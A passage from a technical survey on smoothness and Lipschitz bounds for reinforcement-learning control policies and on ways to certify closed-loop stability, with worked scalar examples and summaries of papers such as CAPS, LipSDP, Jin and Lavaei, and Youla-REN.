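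Reaching a goal set does not imply asymptotic stability. If a nonnegative function falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the goal set, the spacecraft must reach the set within a bounded number of steps, but it could then drift out again or keep moving inside the set. Proving stability also requires showing that trajectories entering the set stay near an equilibrium and converge to it, for example with a local linear argument that holds throughout the goal set.

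## Smooth policies and what smoothness does for stability

Policies trained by reinforcement learning often jump back and forth between large actions. On a real machine this wastes power, overheats motors and wears out parts, so researchers have developed many ways to make policies smoother. A smoother policy is also more stable on some plants, but on others a policy that is too smooth cannot stabilise the plant.

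### Smoothness across states and over time

A policy can be smooth across states, giving similar actions in nearby states, or smooth over time, with each action close to the one before it. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) calls these spatial and temporal smoothness. The policy's Lipschitz constant L measures spatial smoothness, which depends only on the policy. Temporal smoothness is a property of the closed loop, because the plant determines which state comes next.

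The Lipschitz bound gives

‖u(t+1) − u(t)‖ ≤ L‖x(t+1) − x(t)‖,

so a spatially smooth policy is also temporally smooth as long as the state moves slowly. The converse fails. A policy that jumps from full thrust one way to full thrust the other way at x = 3 produces steady actions on every trajectory that stays clear of 3.

Li and van Kampen (2025) prefer the temporal measure for aircraft in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* because it relates directly to how fast an actuator can move. For example, if a control surface turns at no more than 60 degrees a second, its angle can change by at most 0.6 degrees in a hundredth of a second. A Lipschitz constant gives such a limit only if one also knows how fast the state changes.

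Temporal smoothness is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. On the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, the policy u = 0 never changes its action, and the state doubles at every step. The policy u = −2.9x gives x⁺ = −0.9x, so the action changes sign at every step while the state converges to zero. (How smoothly the total reward varies with the policy's parameters is a different question, which matters for training.)

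### Two plants with opposite answers

Take the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u and any policy with π(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant L below 0.5. Then |π(x)| ≤ L|x|, so

|x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + L)|x|,

and the state shrinks by a fixed factor at every step from any starting point. The closed loop is globally exponentially stable whatever the shape of the policy, and the only thing to check is one number. The limit is exact, because u = 0.5x has a constant of 0.5 and gives x⁺ = x.

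This is a case of the small-gain theorem, which says that a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) notes that a policy's Lipschitz constant L bounds its gain. The plant's L2 gain from action to state is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the loop is stable if 2L < 1.

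Now take x⁺ = 2x + u. A linear policy u = −kx gives x⁺ = (2 − k)x, which is stable only if k is between 1 and 3, that is, if the policy's slope is between −3 and −1. Every policy with a Lipschitz constant below 1, linear or not, fails:

|x⁺| ≥ 2|x| − L|x| > |x| for every nonzero x.

Allowing π(0) to be nonzero doesn't make stabilisation possible, because two trajectories that start apart move further apart at every step and so cannot both converge to the same resting point. On this plant, requiring the policy to be smoother eventually rules out every stabilising policy.

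The small-gain theorem cannot certify stability here because the plant is unstable without control, which makes its gain infinite. The same is true of an upright pendulum or a hovering drone, which are among the plants people most want to certify. The Lipschitz constant also does not capture the direction of the policy's response. Both u = −2x and u = 2x have a constant of 2, but the first brings the state to zero in one step and the second quadruples it. Upper and lower bounds on the policy's slope can distinguish them.

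### Delays and sensor errors

A limit on steepness can still help an unstable plant to cope with imperfect measurements. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −kx, and states small enough that the action limits don't matter, the closed loop is stable for k between 0.2 and 2.2. If the policy sees the state one step late, the closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t−1),

which is stable only for k between 0.2 and 1. The delay lowers the upper limit on k and leaves the lower one unchanged. With k = 1.2 the policy is as fast as possible without a delay and reaches zero in one step, but with the delay the state oscillates and grows by about 10 per cent a step. With k = 0.7 it converges in both cases.

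Sensor errors are less straightforward. If the policy sees x + v instead of x, its action changes by at most L‖v‖ for any plant, but the effect on the trajectory also depends on the plant. Suppose the error in the example is at most 0.1. In the worst case, it can keep the state 0.14 from the target with k = 0.7, and 0.63 with the much steeper k = 1.9. With k = 0.25, the distance is 0.5, because the policy hardly reacts to the error but also hardly corrects the deviation it causes.

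### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

Applying these results to a neural network requires its Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on it. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this to other ways of measuring distance and shows that, under a standard assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs. It also notes that for three-layer networks, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Upper bounds can still be computed, but unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a close bound for every network.

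The cheapest bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, where the norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never amplify a change, so the product is a valid bound. It can be loose. The policy u = −0.7x clipped to [−1, 1] is a small network with two ReLU units:

π(x) = 1 − max(0, 0.7x + 1) + max(0, 0.7x − 1).

The first layer's weights are 0.7 and 0.7, with norm 0.99, and the second layer's are −1 and 1, with norm 1.41. Their product is 1.4, twice the true constant of 0.7. The product covers the case where both units push the output in the same direction, but here their output weights have opposite signs.

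LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, gets a tighter bound from a semidefinite program. Compare the network at two states that differ by Δx, and let Δy and Δz be the resulting changes in the input and output of a unit. The slope of a ReLU unit is between 0 and 1, so Δz(Δy − Δz) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies this inequality by a nonnegative weight for each unit and looks for the smallest ρ such that the weighted inequalities together imply ‖Δu‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ. For the clipped policy, weights of 2 give the identity

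0.49Δx² − Δu² = 2Δz₁(0.7Δx − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(0.7Δx − Δz₂) + (0.7Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)².

No term on the right can be negative, so |Δu| ≤ 0.7|Δx|, and the bound is exact.

It isn't exact for every network, and it takes longer to compute. With one weight per unit, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes such methods as still much less scalable than the product of norms. That matters less for control than for large image networks, because a policy with two hidden layers of 256 units is near the small end of the range Fazlyab and colleagues timed.

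A search for pairs of nearby states with very different actions gives a lower bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant. This bound helps in judging how loose an upper bound is, but it cannot certify anything.

### Penalising uneven actions during training

Most work on smooth policies does not compute a bound at all and instead adds a penalty to the training loss. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known version, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness). Its penalty is

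λ_T‖π(x) − π(x⁺)‖ + λ_S‖π(x) − π(x̃)‖,

where x⁺ is the next state, x̃ is x plus random noise, and λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the temporal and spatial terms. Both terms are zero for a policy that always outputs the same action. Such a policy leaves an unstable plant unstable, so training produces a stabilising policy only if the reward outweighs the penalty.

Mysore and colleagues flew a small quadrotor with policies trained in simulation. An earlier policy, trained with a reward tuned for smoothness, drew 22.9 amps on average and had a tracking error of 5.2 degrees per second. The CAPS policies drew 4.9 amps, but their error was 9.3 degrees per second. A conventional controller drew 8.1 amps and had the lowest error, 5.0 degrees per second. All ten independently trained CAPS policies were fit to fly, while most policies from the earlier method were not, which is good evidence that CAPS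 helps policies carry over from simulation to hardware.

They also tried the simpler remedy of filtering the output of a trained policy. On a one-dimensional task, one filter caused a complete loss of control. The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u shows how this can happen. With u = −2.1x the closed loop is x⁺ = −0.9x, which is stable but jerky. Replacing each action by its average with the previous one gives

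x(t+1) = 0.15x(t) − 1.05x(t−1),

and the state now grows by about 2.5 per cent a step. Averaging makes the signal smoother, but it also delays the response.

Later penalties try to avoid smoothing the policy where it needs to change quickly. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, compares the policy at x and at a random point x̃ in a box whose size depends on how far the state has just moved:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + wᵢ(x⁺ᵢ − xᵢ), with each wᵢ drawn uniformly from about −σ to σ.

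The penalty is the squared difference between the two distributions over actions, divided by max|wᵢ| plus a small constant. L2C2 applies a similar penalty to the value function. Near an equilibrium the state barely moves, so the box is tiny and, if the policy's randomness stays the same, even a steep policy receives almost no penalty there. The penalty therefore allows the policy to be as steep as stability requires, but doesn't prevent it from being too steep.

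Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalise changes in the rate at which the action changes. For a single action variable, and without a small constant that prevents division by zero, the penalty in Grad-CAPS is

|u(t+1) − 2u(t) + u(t−1)| · tanh(1/|u(t+1) − u(t−1)|).

If the action rises by 10 and then by 15, the penalty is 0.2. If it rises by 15 and then falls by 10, the penalty is 4.9. The temporal term of CAPS would penalize both sequences equally. On the simulated running task Half-Cheetah, SAC scored 13,060 on its own, 10,126 with CAPS and 13,092 with Grad-CAPS. But Grad-CAPS reduced the average change between consecutive actions by only 10 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for CAPS, so part of its higher score over CAPS comes from smoothing less. On the Humanoid task, Grad-CAPS scored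 higher than CAPS and was almost as smooth.

ASAP, the method of Kwak and Hwang, needs no artificial states. It treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. An extra output of the policy network, p, learns to predict the next action from the current state, and the spatial penalty is

‖π(x(t)) − p(x(t−1))‖².

Training moves the prediction and the action towards each other, with a separate weight for each direction. The temporal term is a squared version of the Grad-CAPS penalty. If the plant and the policy were both deterministic, only one state could follow x(t−1), and an accurate predictor would make the spatial penalty zero however steep the policy was. The method therefore depends on noise or exploration to produce different states after x(t−1).

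Across six tasks with PPO, ASAP lowered the average smoothness score by 43 per cent. The score weights each frequency in the action signal by its amplitude. On the Walker task, ASAP raised the return from 2,654 to 3,128, but on pendulum swing-up every penalty lowered it, from −169 with PPO alone to −179 with ASAP and to between −199 and −238 with CAPS, L2C2 and Grad-CAPS. The standard deviations on the pendulum were large, from 93 to 173. With SAC on the same task, no penalty lowered the return by as much as four points.

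Choosing the weight of a penalty takes trial and error. Li and van Kampen instead set a limit on the change in action, derived from the actuator's maximum rate, and raise the weight when the policy exceeds that limit. Like the stability multiplier in LC-SAC, this method responds to violations during training but does not prevent them. An extended version of their paper also analyzes uniform ultimate boundedness for a constant weight. Like practical stability, this property does not require convergence.

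None of these penalties bounds the Lipschitz constant. Like the Lyapunov penalties, they average over sampled states and can miss a sharp jump.

### Networks with a built-in limit

An alternative is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen number γ, whatever training does to its weights. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix A by its norm:

W = A/‖A‖.

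Each layer then has a constant of at most 1, and scaling the network by γ gives the desired limit. This method relies on the product of norms, so it has the same weakness. Applying a limit of 0.3 to the two-unit network above would reduce its true slope to 0.15. The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u needs a slope steeper than 0.2, so the state would grow by 5 per cent a step, even though some policies with a constant of 0.3 stabilise the plant.

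The Sandwich layer draws on the same inequalities as LipSDP. It computes

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ s(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where s applies an activation function such as ReLU to each unit, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. For a single unit, Ψ cancels and the slope is at most 2AB in magnitude. This cannot exceed 1 because A² + B² = 1. The full policy passes √γx through a chain of such layers and multiplies the result by √γ. The individual weight matrices may have norms above 1, which gives training more freedom than spectral normalisation does.

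LipsNet lets the limit vary from state to state. According to Kwak and Hwang, it normalises the network using the norm of its Jacobian (the matrix of the policy's partial derivatives), which adds computation each time the policy runs. It does not ensure steady actions over time. On the Hopper task, adding ASAP's penalties to LipsNet cut the smoothness score from 0.84 to 0.38 and also raised the average return.

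The choice of layer can matter as much as the limit. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained policies to play the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The lower bounds in this table come from a search for sensitive inputs.

| Network | Limit γ | Lower bound on the true constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
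| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.1 | −18.7 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 |
| Sandwich | 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 |

With γ = 20, spectral normalisation produced a policy that was far smoother than the limit required and lost almost every point. With γ = 60, the spectrally normalised and Sandwich networks were about equally steep but still scored very differently, so excess smoothness does not fully explain the gap. Barbara and colleagues attribute it partly to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent. They also observed that networks with spectral normalisation trained very slowly.

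### Pendulum swing-up with a limited slope

Barbara and colleagues also used PPO to train policies that swing up a pendulum, some limited by Sandwich layers and some without a limit. They tuned the training settings for the network without a limit and reused them for the others, so the comparison does not favour the limited policies.

Under normal conditions the limit barely lowered the score, from −153 for the unconstrained policy to −157 for the policy with γ = 4. When the measurements were delayed by two time steps, or 0.1 seconds, only the limited policy could still hold the pendulum upright. The same happened when errors of size at most 0.11, optimised to lower the reward, were added to the measurements. The limited policy showed only small oscillations around the upright position. Across ten training runs at each setting, tested from 1,024 starting states, robustness declined gradually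 as γ rose.

The limit explains the resistance to sensor errors fairly directly. With γ = 4, an error of 0.11 can change the torque by at most 0.44 newton-metres. In the unconstrained policy, states that get full torque in one direction lie right next to states that get full torque in the other, so a tiny error can change the torque by 2 newton-metres. The delay result resembles the scalar example, where a delay lowers the largest slope that works.

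With γ = 3, however, performance fell. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the optimal swing-up policy not being smooth, which they cite as well known. The policy is not smooth because the task is symmetric. A pendulum hanging straight down can start swinging left or right equally well. A continuous policy that treats left and right alike must output zero torque there, so the pendulum would never move. A good policy instead switches abruptly between opposite torques along certain boundaries in the state space. With γ = 4 the switch has to spread over a distance of at least 0.5 in the policy's inputs, and with γ = 3 over at least 0.67, which leaves a wider band of states with too little torque.

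The second scalar plant suggests another possible cause. Near the upright position, the torque has to grow faster with the angle than gravity's pull does, so stability requires a minimum slope. The experiment doesn't show which effect caused the drop at γ = 3.

### Why a slope limit alone proves nothing about stability

The delay and attack experiments measure robustness, meaning how much disturbance a policy tolerates before its performance drops. They cover one plant, a finite set of starting states and the particular disturbances applied. Gradient descent found the attacks, and it can miss stronger ones. The Pong results also measure robustness, but they are irrelevant to stability because the game has no equilibrium for the policy to restore. The CAPS flights and the smoothness scores of the other penalties measure how smooth the actions are, along with power use and task performance.

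The only proven guarantee among these results is that an error v in the measured state changes the action by at most γ‖v‖. This bound does not depend on the plant's dynamics, so it cannot imply closed-loop stability. For example, a policy that always outputs zero torque has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it satisfies every such bound, but it never swings the pendulum up.

A proof has to combine the slope with a model of the plant. For an unstable plant, it can start from a controller that is already known to work. On x⁺ = 2x + u, write the policy as

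π(x) = −2x + r(x), with r(0) = 0.

The closed loop is then x⁺ = r(x), which is stable if the learned remainder r has a Lipschitz constant below 1. The linear part of the policy stabilises the plant, and the bound applies only to r. Since r may have any slope between −1 and 1, the whole policy may have any slope between −3 and −1, the full range that stabilises this plant.

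## Certifying stability from bounds on the policy's slope

*Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) uses upper and lower bounds on a policy's slope to certify stability for plants with many state variables. The proof assumes nothing else about the policy, so the certificate covers every policy within those bounds, regardless of the network's size or how training changes its weights.

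### A scalar example

Take the continuous-time closed loop

ẋ = −x + π(x) + e, with π(0) = 0,

where e is the noise that a learning algorithm adds to the action in order to explore. Suppose that the slope of π never exceeds b. Then xπ(x) ≤ bx² for positive and negative x alike, so V = x²/2 changes at the rate

V̇ = −x² + xπ(x) + xe ≤ −(1 − b)x² + xe.

Without noise, V falls at every nonzero state if b < 1, and the closed loop is then asymptotically stable from every starting state.

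Now let b = 0.5 and include the noise. Since xe is at most x²/4 + e², V̇ ≤ −x²/4 + e². If the system starts at rest, integrating this inequality shows that the energy of the state is at most four times the energy of the noise, because V cannot be negative. The L2 gain from e to x is therefore at most 2. This bound is tight, because the policy π(x) = 0.5x has a gain of exactly 2.

This argument does not use the lower slope bound. The policy −5x passes, as it should, since it gives the stable system ẋ = −6x. It fails the small-gain condition, which requires the policy's Lipschitz constant to be below 1 because the plant's gain from action to state is 1.

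The inequality for V̇ holds at each instant, so the policy may change over time as long as π(0) = 0 throughout. If training shifts the output at the target to a constant c, the shift acts like noise that never stops, and the proof guarantees only that the state ends up within 2|c| of the target. Exploration noise at a fixed level also has unlimited energy over time. Jin and Lavaei reduce the noise during training and set it to zero in deployment.

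### Several states and actions

With more variables, each action i has a slope with respect to each state variable j, and each slope has a lower bound l_ij and an upper bound h_ij. To use them, move from the origin to x by changing one coordinate at a time. Let q_ij be the resulting change in action i when coordinate j changes. These changes add up to the action, and each satisfies

(q_ij − l_ij x_j)(h_ij x_j − q_ij) ≥ 0,

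because q_ij lies between l_ij x_j and h_ij x_j.

These quadratic constraints can describe a policy much more closely than a single Lipschitz constant. Jin and Lavaei give the example of a function with two outputs. The first depends only on x₁, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6, and the second depends only on x₂, with a slope between −1 and 1. The function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but so do many functions in which each output depends on both variables. Bounding each slope separately excludes those functions, because the first output's slope in x₂ and the second output's slope in x₁ are set to zero.

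For a plant ẋ = Ax + B(π(x) + e), the certificate is a storage function V(x) = xᵀPx together with a nonnegative weight λ_ij for each constraint. A storage function resembles a Lyapunov function but may rise while noise feeds energy into the system. A semidefinite program looks for P and the weights such that

V̇ + Σ λ_ij(q_ij − l_ij x_j)(h_ij x_j − q_ij) < γ‖e‖² − ‖x‖²/γ

for every nonzero combination of x, q and e. For any policy within the bounds the sum is at least zero, so the inequality still holds without it. Integrating what remains shows that the L2 gain is at most γ. When the noise stops, V falls at every nonzero state and is an ordinary Lyapunov function.

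In the scalar example with b = 0.5 and any finite lower bound, the program has a solution for every γ above 2, so its bound is as tight as the one from the direct argument. In general, the program becomes a linear matrix inequality once the slope bounds and γ are fixed. Jin and Lavaei start with a small γ, raise it until a solution exists, and repeat this for other slope bounds. The number of unknowns grows with the number of states and actions but not with the number of weights in the network.

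Most plants also have a nonlinear part g(x). Jin and Lavaei treat it as a second unknown block and describe it by integral quadratic constraints, a framework that Megretski and Rantzer proposed in 1997. Under such a constraint, the integral over time of a chosen quadratic expression in the block's input and output is never negative. The expression may contain filtered versions of the signals, which lets it relate the input at one time to the output at another. The Zames–Falb constraints do this for monotone functions with limited slope. The semidefinite program then includes constraints on both the policy and g, and its proof covers every g that satisfies its constraints. Covering more functions can tighten the limit on the policy. If the scalar plant had an extra unknown term with slope anywhere between 0 and 0.3, the limit on b would drop from 1 to 0.7.

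### Safe policies that the program rejects

The program can fail even when every fixed policy within the bounds stabilises the plant. Consider a lightly damped mass on a spring,

ẍ = −x − 0.2ẋ + π(x),

with the slope of π between −3 and 0. Any fixed policy in this range acts as a second spring, so friction brings the mass to rest. But suppose that the policy is zero whenever the mass moves outwards and −3x whenever it moves back. The mass then passes the centre 59 per cent faster each time. A proof that allows the policy to change arbitrarily has to reject these slope bounds, although no ordinary training process would change the policy twice in every swing.

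For linear plants, Jin and Lavaei define a surrogate system in which the pieces q_ij are separate unknown blocks that may respond to whole signals instead of just the current state. If this surrogate is stable for all blocks within the bounds, the program has a solution. So if the program has no solution, the surrogate is not robustly stable, but the blocks that destabilize it may not correspond to any actual policy.

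### Aircraft formation and grid frequency

Jin and Lavaei tested the method on two simulated tasks in which several policies learn at once. In the first, four aircraft fly in formation and each policy observes only the distances to neighbouring aircraft. In the second, generators in a 39-bus model of the New England power grid adjust their mechanical power to restore the grid's phase angles and frequency after a disturbance. The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant that the program certified for each policy.

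| Information about the policies | Formation flight | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each policy receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the signs of slopes seen in training | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Accounting for the missing observations raises the limit by half in both tasks (the paper calls the increase from 0.4 to 0.6 a doubling). This is safe because a policy cannot respond to a measurement it does not receive. Training can also enforce the limit by scaling down a network's weight matrices whenever its Lipschitz constant exceeds the certified value. According to Jin and Lavaei, the aircraft policies stayed within the limit of 1.2 throughout training.

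The limits of 2.5 and 1.1 have weaker support. Jin and Lavaei monitored the slopes during training, and where a slope had been consistently positive, they allowed it to be only slightly negative in the program. On the grid, for example, the slopes they examined stayed between −0.1 and 1 or between −1 and 0.1. The proof needs these bounds to hold at every state, but the slopes were monitored only at states that the policies visited. A later update could also reverse a slope's sign, and scaling down the weights would not prevent that. A network built to be monotone in the relevant observations would guarantee the signs at every state.

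The learned policies did better than the controllers they started from. In one typical run of each task, the cost fell from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. In longer training on the grid, policies without a slope limit at first scored slightly better than those with one. After about 500 iterations they deteriorated while their Lipschitz constants kept growing, and they eventually lost all their gains and began to destabilise the grid. The policies with a limit kept their improvement. This is good evidence for limiting slopes during training, but it does not show how close the certified limits are to the true ones, because the unlimited slopes grew well past the certified limits.

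### Three premises

Jin and Lavaei's theorem requires the linear part of the plant to be stable without the learned policy. This is unavoidable if the slope bounds include zero, because they then allow a policy that does nothing. The scalar argument would also work for the unstable plant ẋ = x + π(x) if every slope were below −1, but it is simpler to treat a stabilising base controller as part of the plant. Both experiments do this, so there the theorem certifies learned improvements to controllers that already worked.

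Limits on the action cause a more serious problem, because they rule out a global certificate of this kind for any unstable plant. Every real motor has a maximum torque, and once the policy reaches it the action stops changing, so the slope is zero. Slope bounds that hold everywhere must therefore include zero, which means they also allow a policy that always outputs zero, and an unstable plant diverges under that policy. A different semidefinite program would not help, since bounded actions cannot stabilise an unstable linear plant from every state. The borderline plant ẋ = u can be stabilised by clipping −x to [−1, 1], which brings every state to zero, but it still has no finite L2 gain, because a constant disturbance of 2 exceeds the largest action and the state grows without bound.

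The remaining premise is that the slope bounds hold wherever trajectories go. Suppose that the policy in the first example is 0.5x between −1 and 1 but has a slope of 3 outside that interval. Inside the interval, the certificate gives an L2 gain of 2. But constant noise of e = 0.6 drives the state past 1, and once the state passes 1.25, it diverges even if the noise stops.

To rule this out, a proof must also limit the noise. In the example, V̇ ≤ e²/2, so if the state starts at rest, noise with total energy below 1 cannot push it beyond 1. In general, V can rise by at most γ times the noise energy. The argument would be complete if the state started in a sublevel set of V that still fit inside the region after its level was raised by that amount. Jin and Lavaei's theorem does not include this step. Their constraints on the plants assume roll angles within 90 degrees and phase differences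 within 60 degrees, but the proof doesn't show that trajectories stay within those limits.

### Using the network's weights

The last two problems become easier to handle if the proof uses the actual network. For the clipped policy from earlier, with x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the slope is zero beyond |x| = 1.43, so a slope certificate cannot extend further. But V = x² decreases exactly when the ratio of the action to the state is between −2.2 and −0.2. On the interval from −a to a, with a above 1.43, this ratio lies between −0.7 and −1/a. It therefore stays within the required range for every a below 5, and a certificate based on the ratio recovers the whole region of attraction. Control theorists call limits on such a ratio a sector, or a local sector if they hold only on an interval.

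*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) applies local sectors to every unit of the network.

1. Choose a range for the inputs of the first layer and use interval arithmetic to compute ranges for the later layers.
2. Find a sector for each unit on its range. For tanh on [−1, 1], the ratio of output to input lies between 0.76 and 1, whereas on the whole line it can be anywhere between 0 and 1.
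3. Solve a semidefinite program for a quadratic V and one nonnegative weight per unit, such that V falls whenever all the sector inequalities hold.
4. In the same program, require the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 to lie where the first-layer inputs stay within the chosen range.

A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it, so the sectors remain valid and the state converges. Slope bounds alone do not show that a trajectory stays in the region where they hold. Wider ranges allow a larger ellipsoid but loosen the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying several ranges and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

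Yin and colleagues tested the method on two policies already trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh units. The first policy balances a pendulum using a motor whose maximum torque is slightly less than gravity's. They fixed its biases at zero during training, which puts the equilibrium exactly at the origin. In the analysis, they treated the sine in the dynamics as an unknown block and the motor's limit as another local sector. The program found an ellipsoid within 0.73 radians (42 degrees) of upright. This pendulum is an easy test because its friction is high, producing about two thirds of gravity's maximum torque at just one radian per second.

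The second policy steers a car in a lane at 28 metres per second, with four state variables and an unknown actuator error with a gain of up to 0.1. Yin and colleagues added constraints that relate each unit's values at consecutive time steps, which capture its slope as well as its sector. The determinant they use to measure the size of the ellipsoid rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. This determinant is proportional to the square of the volume, not to the volume as they state, so the certified region grew by about 85 per cent. The extra constraints add one state variable to V for each unit, 64 in this case, which makes the program slower.

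Each of these certificates applies to one set of network weights, so every training update requires a new certificate. Jin and Lavaei cite this as a reason to ignore the network weights, and add that the computation quickly becomes intractable for larger networks. A policy with two layers of 256 units would need eight times as many sector weights as the policies above.

The same inequalities can guide training. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) combines gradient-based reinforcement learning with a projection, which moves the controller's parameters back into a convex set where a stability condition holds. The controller is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a network with memory whose hidden units can depend on one another within a time step. The method does not need a stabilising linear controller to start from,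 and it allows nonlinear plants, including those modelled by neural networks. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) likewise turns constraints on the activations into linear matrix inequalities to design a controller, and acknowledges that this makes the design conservative.

### Policies that are stable by construction

A projection is unnecessary if every choice of weights gives a stable closed loop. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) achieves this by combining RENs with the Youla parameterization, a classical description of all stabilising linear controllers. Training can then use ordinary gradient descent with any reward because, under the method's assumptions, no update can make the closed loop unstable.

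For example, the base controller u = −0.7x stabilizes the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w when the action has no limits. If the learned part added to this controller is a function r(x) of the state, the small-gain argument works only if its Lipschitz constant is below 0.5. The Youla approach instead predicts the next state as 1.2x + u at each step and gives the learned part only the prediction error. With a perfect model, this error is the disturbance w, which does not depend on the learned part's actions. The learned part therefore creates no new feedback loop and may be any stable system, however large its gain.

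Such a policy can be stable and still perform poorly. If the learned part multiplies the prediction error by 100, the closed loop is still stable, but a disturbance of 0.01 moves the state by about 1 two steps later. The stability result also depends on the model's accuracy. If the true plant is x⁺ = 1.3x + u + w, the prediction error contains a tenth of the previous state, which puts the learned part back in a feedback loop. The small-gain theorem then limits the learned part's gain to 4, and a constant multiplier of 4 or more destroys stability.

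Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, extended the theory to nonlinear plants with disturbances and partial measurements. They require contraction, which means that any two trajectories with the same inputs converge to each other exponentially. They chose this over ordinary stability, which concerns a single equilibrium, because a learned policy has to cope with many operating conditions, some of them absent from the training data. For linear plants, and for nonlinear plants with a fully measured state, they prove that the Youla form gives only contracting closed loops with a finite Lipschitz bound, and that it can represent every policy that produces such a closed loop.

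The guarantee weakens when a nonlinear plant has unmeasured states or the state estimate is inexact. Barbara and colleagues give the example

x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + w (omitting a known reference input),

with an observer that simulates the same equation without w. The learned part is u = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0), where ỹ is the difference between the plant and the observer. With a constant disturbance of 2, trajectories from different starting states never converge to each other. The absolute value makes ỹ depend on u, and this creates the feedback loop that the method is meant to avoid. The trajectories still stay bounded, because in the long run ỹ cannot exceed 4 whatever the learned part does. Barbara and colleagues prove a similar bound in general, with a size proportional to the disturbance. To restore full contraction, they limit the learned part's gain by a small-gain condition.

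All of this requires a stabilising base controller and an observer that reproduces the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. Model-free reinforcement learning provides neither. When both are available, the method is most useful for rewards that do not encourage stability, such as purely economic ones, and for training runs too short to reveal a slow divergence.

### Training first and certifying afterwards

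Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, return to checking a finished policy, but for a wider class of networks. Their controller computes

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d,

where y is the measurement, η contains the hidden units and φ applies the activation function. An ordinary layered network is the special case in which W passes values only from earlier layers to later ones. With other choices of W, the hidden units depend on each other in a loop, and the equation might have no solution or several. It has exactly one if the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1, and training can maintain this condition by projecting W after each update.

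After training, the designer tests the controller with a linear matrix inequality built from sector bounds. If the inequality has a solution, the controller passes and the closed loop is exponentially stable. Otherwise, the designer can retrain with a penalty on the violation or change the network. The guarantee does not depend on how training went, but training may never produce a controller that passes.

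The paper's certified example uses the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u without action limits, and two hidden units that depend on each other. The certificate bounds the discounted cost by 1.30x², and the exact cost is 1.07x². The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.5 instead of replacing them with zero, so their sector runs from 0.5 to 1. The test would fail with ordinary ReLUs, whose sector includes zero. Because K is zero in this example, the test would then have to cover a controller that does nothing on an unstable plant.

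The policies that make the best use of a limited actuator often fail global tests. For x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with actions between −1 and 1 and starting states spread evenly over the same interval, Calafiore and El Ghaoui compare the policy −1.5x, clipped to the limits, with all linear controllers that respect them. A linear controller's slope can be at most 1 in magnitude, because a steeper one would exceed the limits for starting states near ±1. They prove by direct calculation that the mean squared state after one step is at least 1/12 for a linear controller, compared with 1/36 for the clipped policy, which brings every starting state to zero within two steps. They also note that any certificate for an unstable plant with hard action limits has to be regional.

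Calafiore and El Ghaoui did not train a network in any of the paper's three numerical examples. They specified the certified controller directly, derived the clipped policy by hand, and built the third controller by clipping a linear regulator, whose cost they estimated by simulation. How often a policy trained by reinforcement learning would pass the acceptance test is therefore unknown.

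## Lyapunov exponents and the smoothness of the return

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby trajectories of a closed loop separate. Anyone who can simulate the loop can estimate it, even for a policy far too large to certify. An estimate from sampled trajectories is not a proof, but it can reveal that a policy with a high return does not settle.

### Measuring separation

Start the closed loop from two states a tiny distance δ apart. If the distance changes on average by a factor e^λ per step, then λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Different directions can have different exponents, and the largest is

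λ₁ = lim (t→∞) lim (δ→0) (1/t) ln(‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖/δ),

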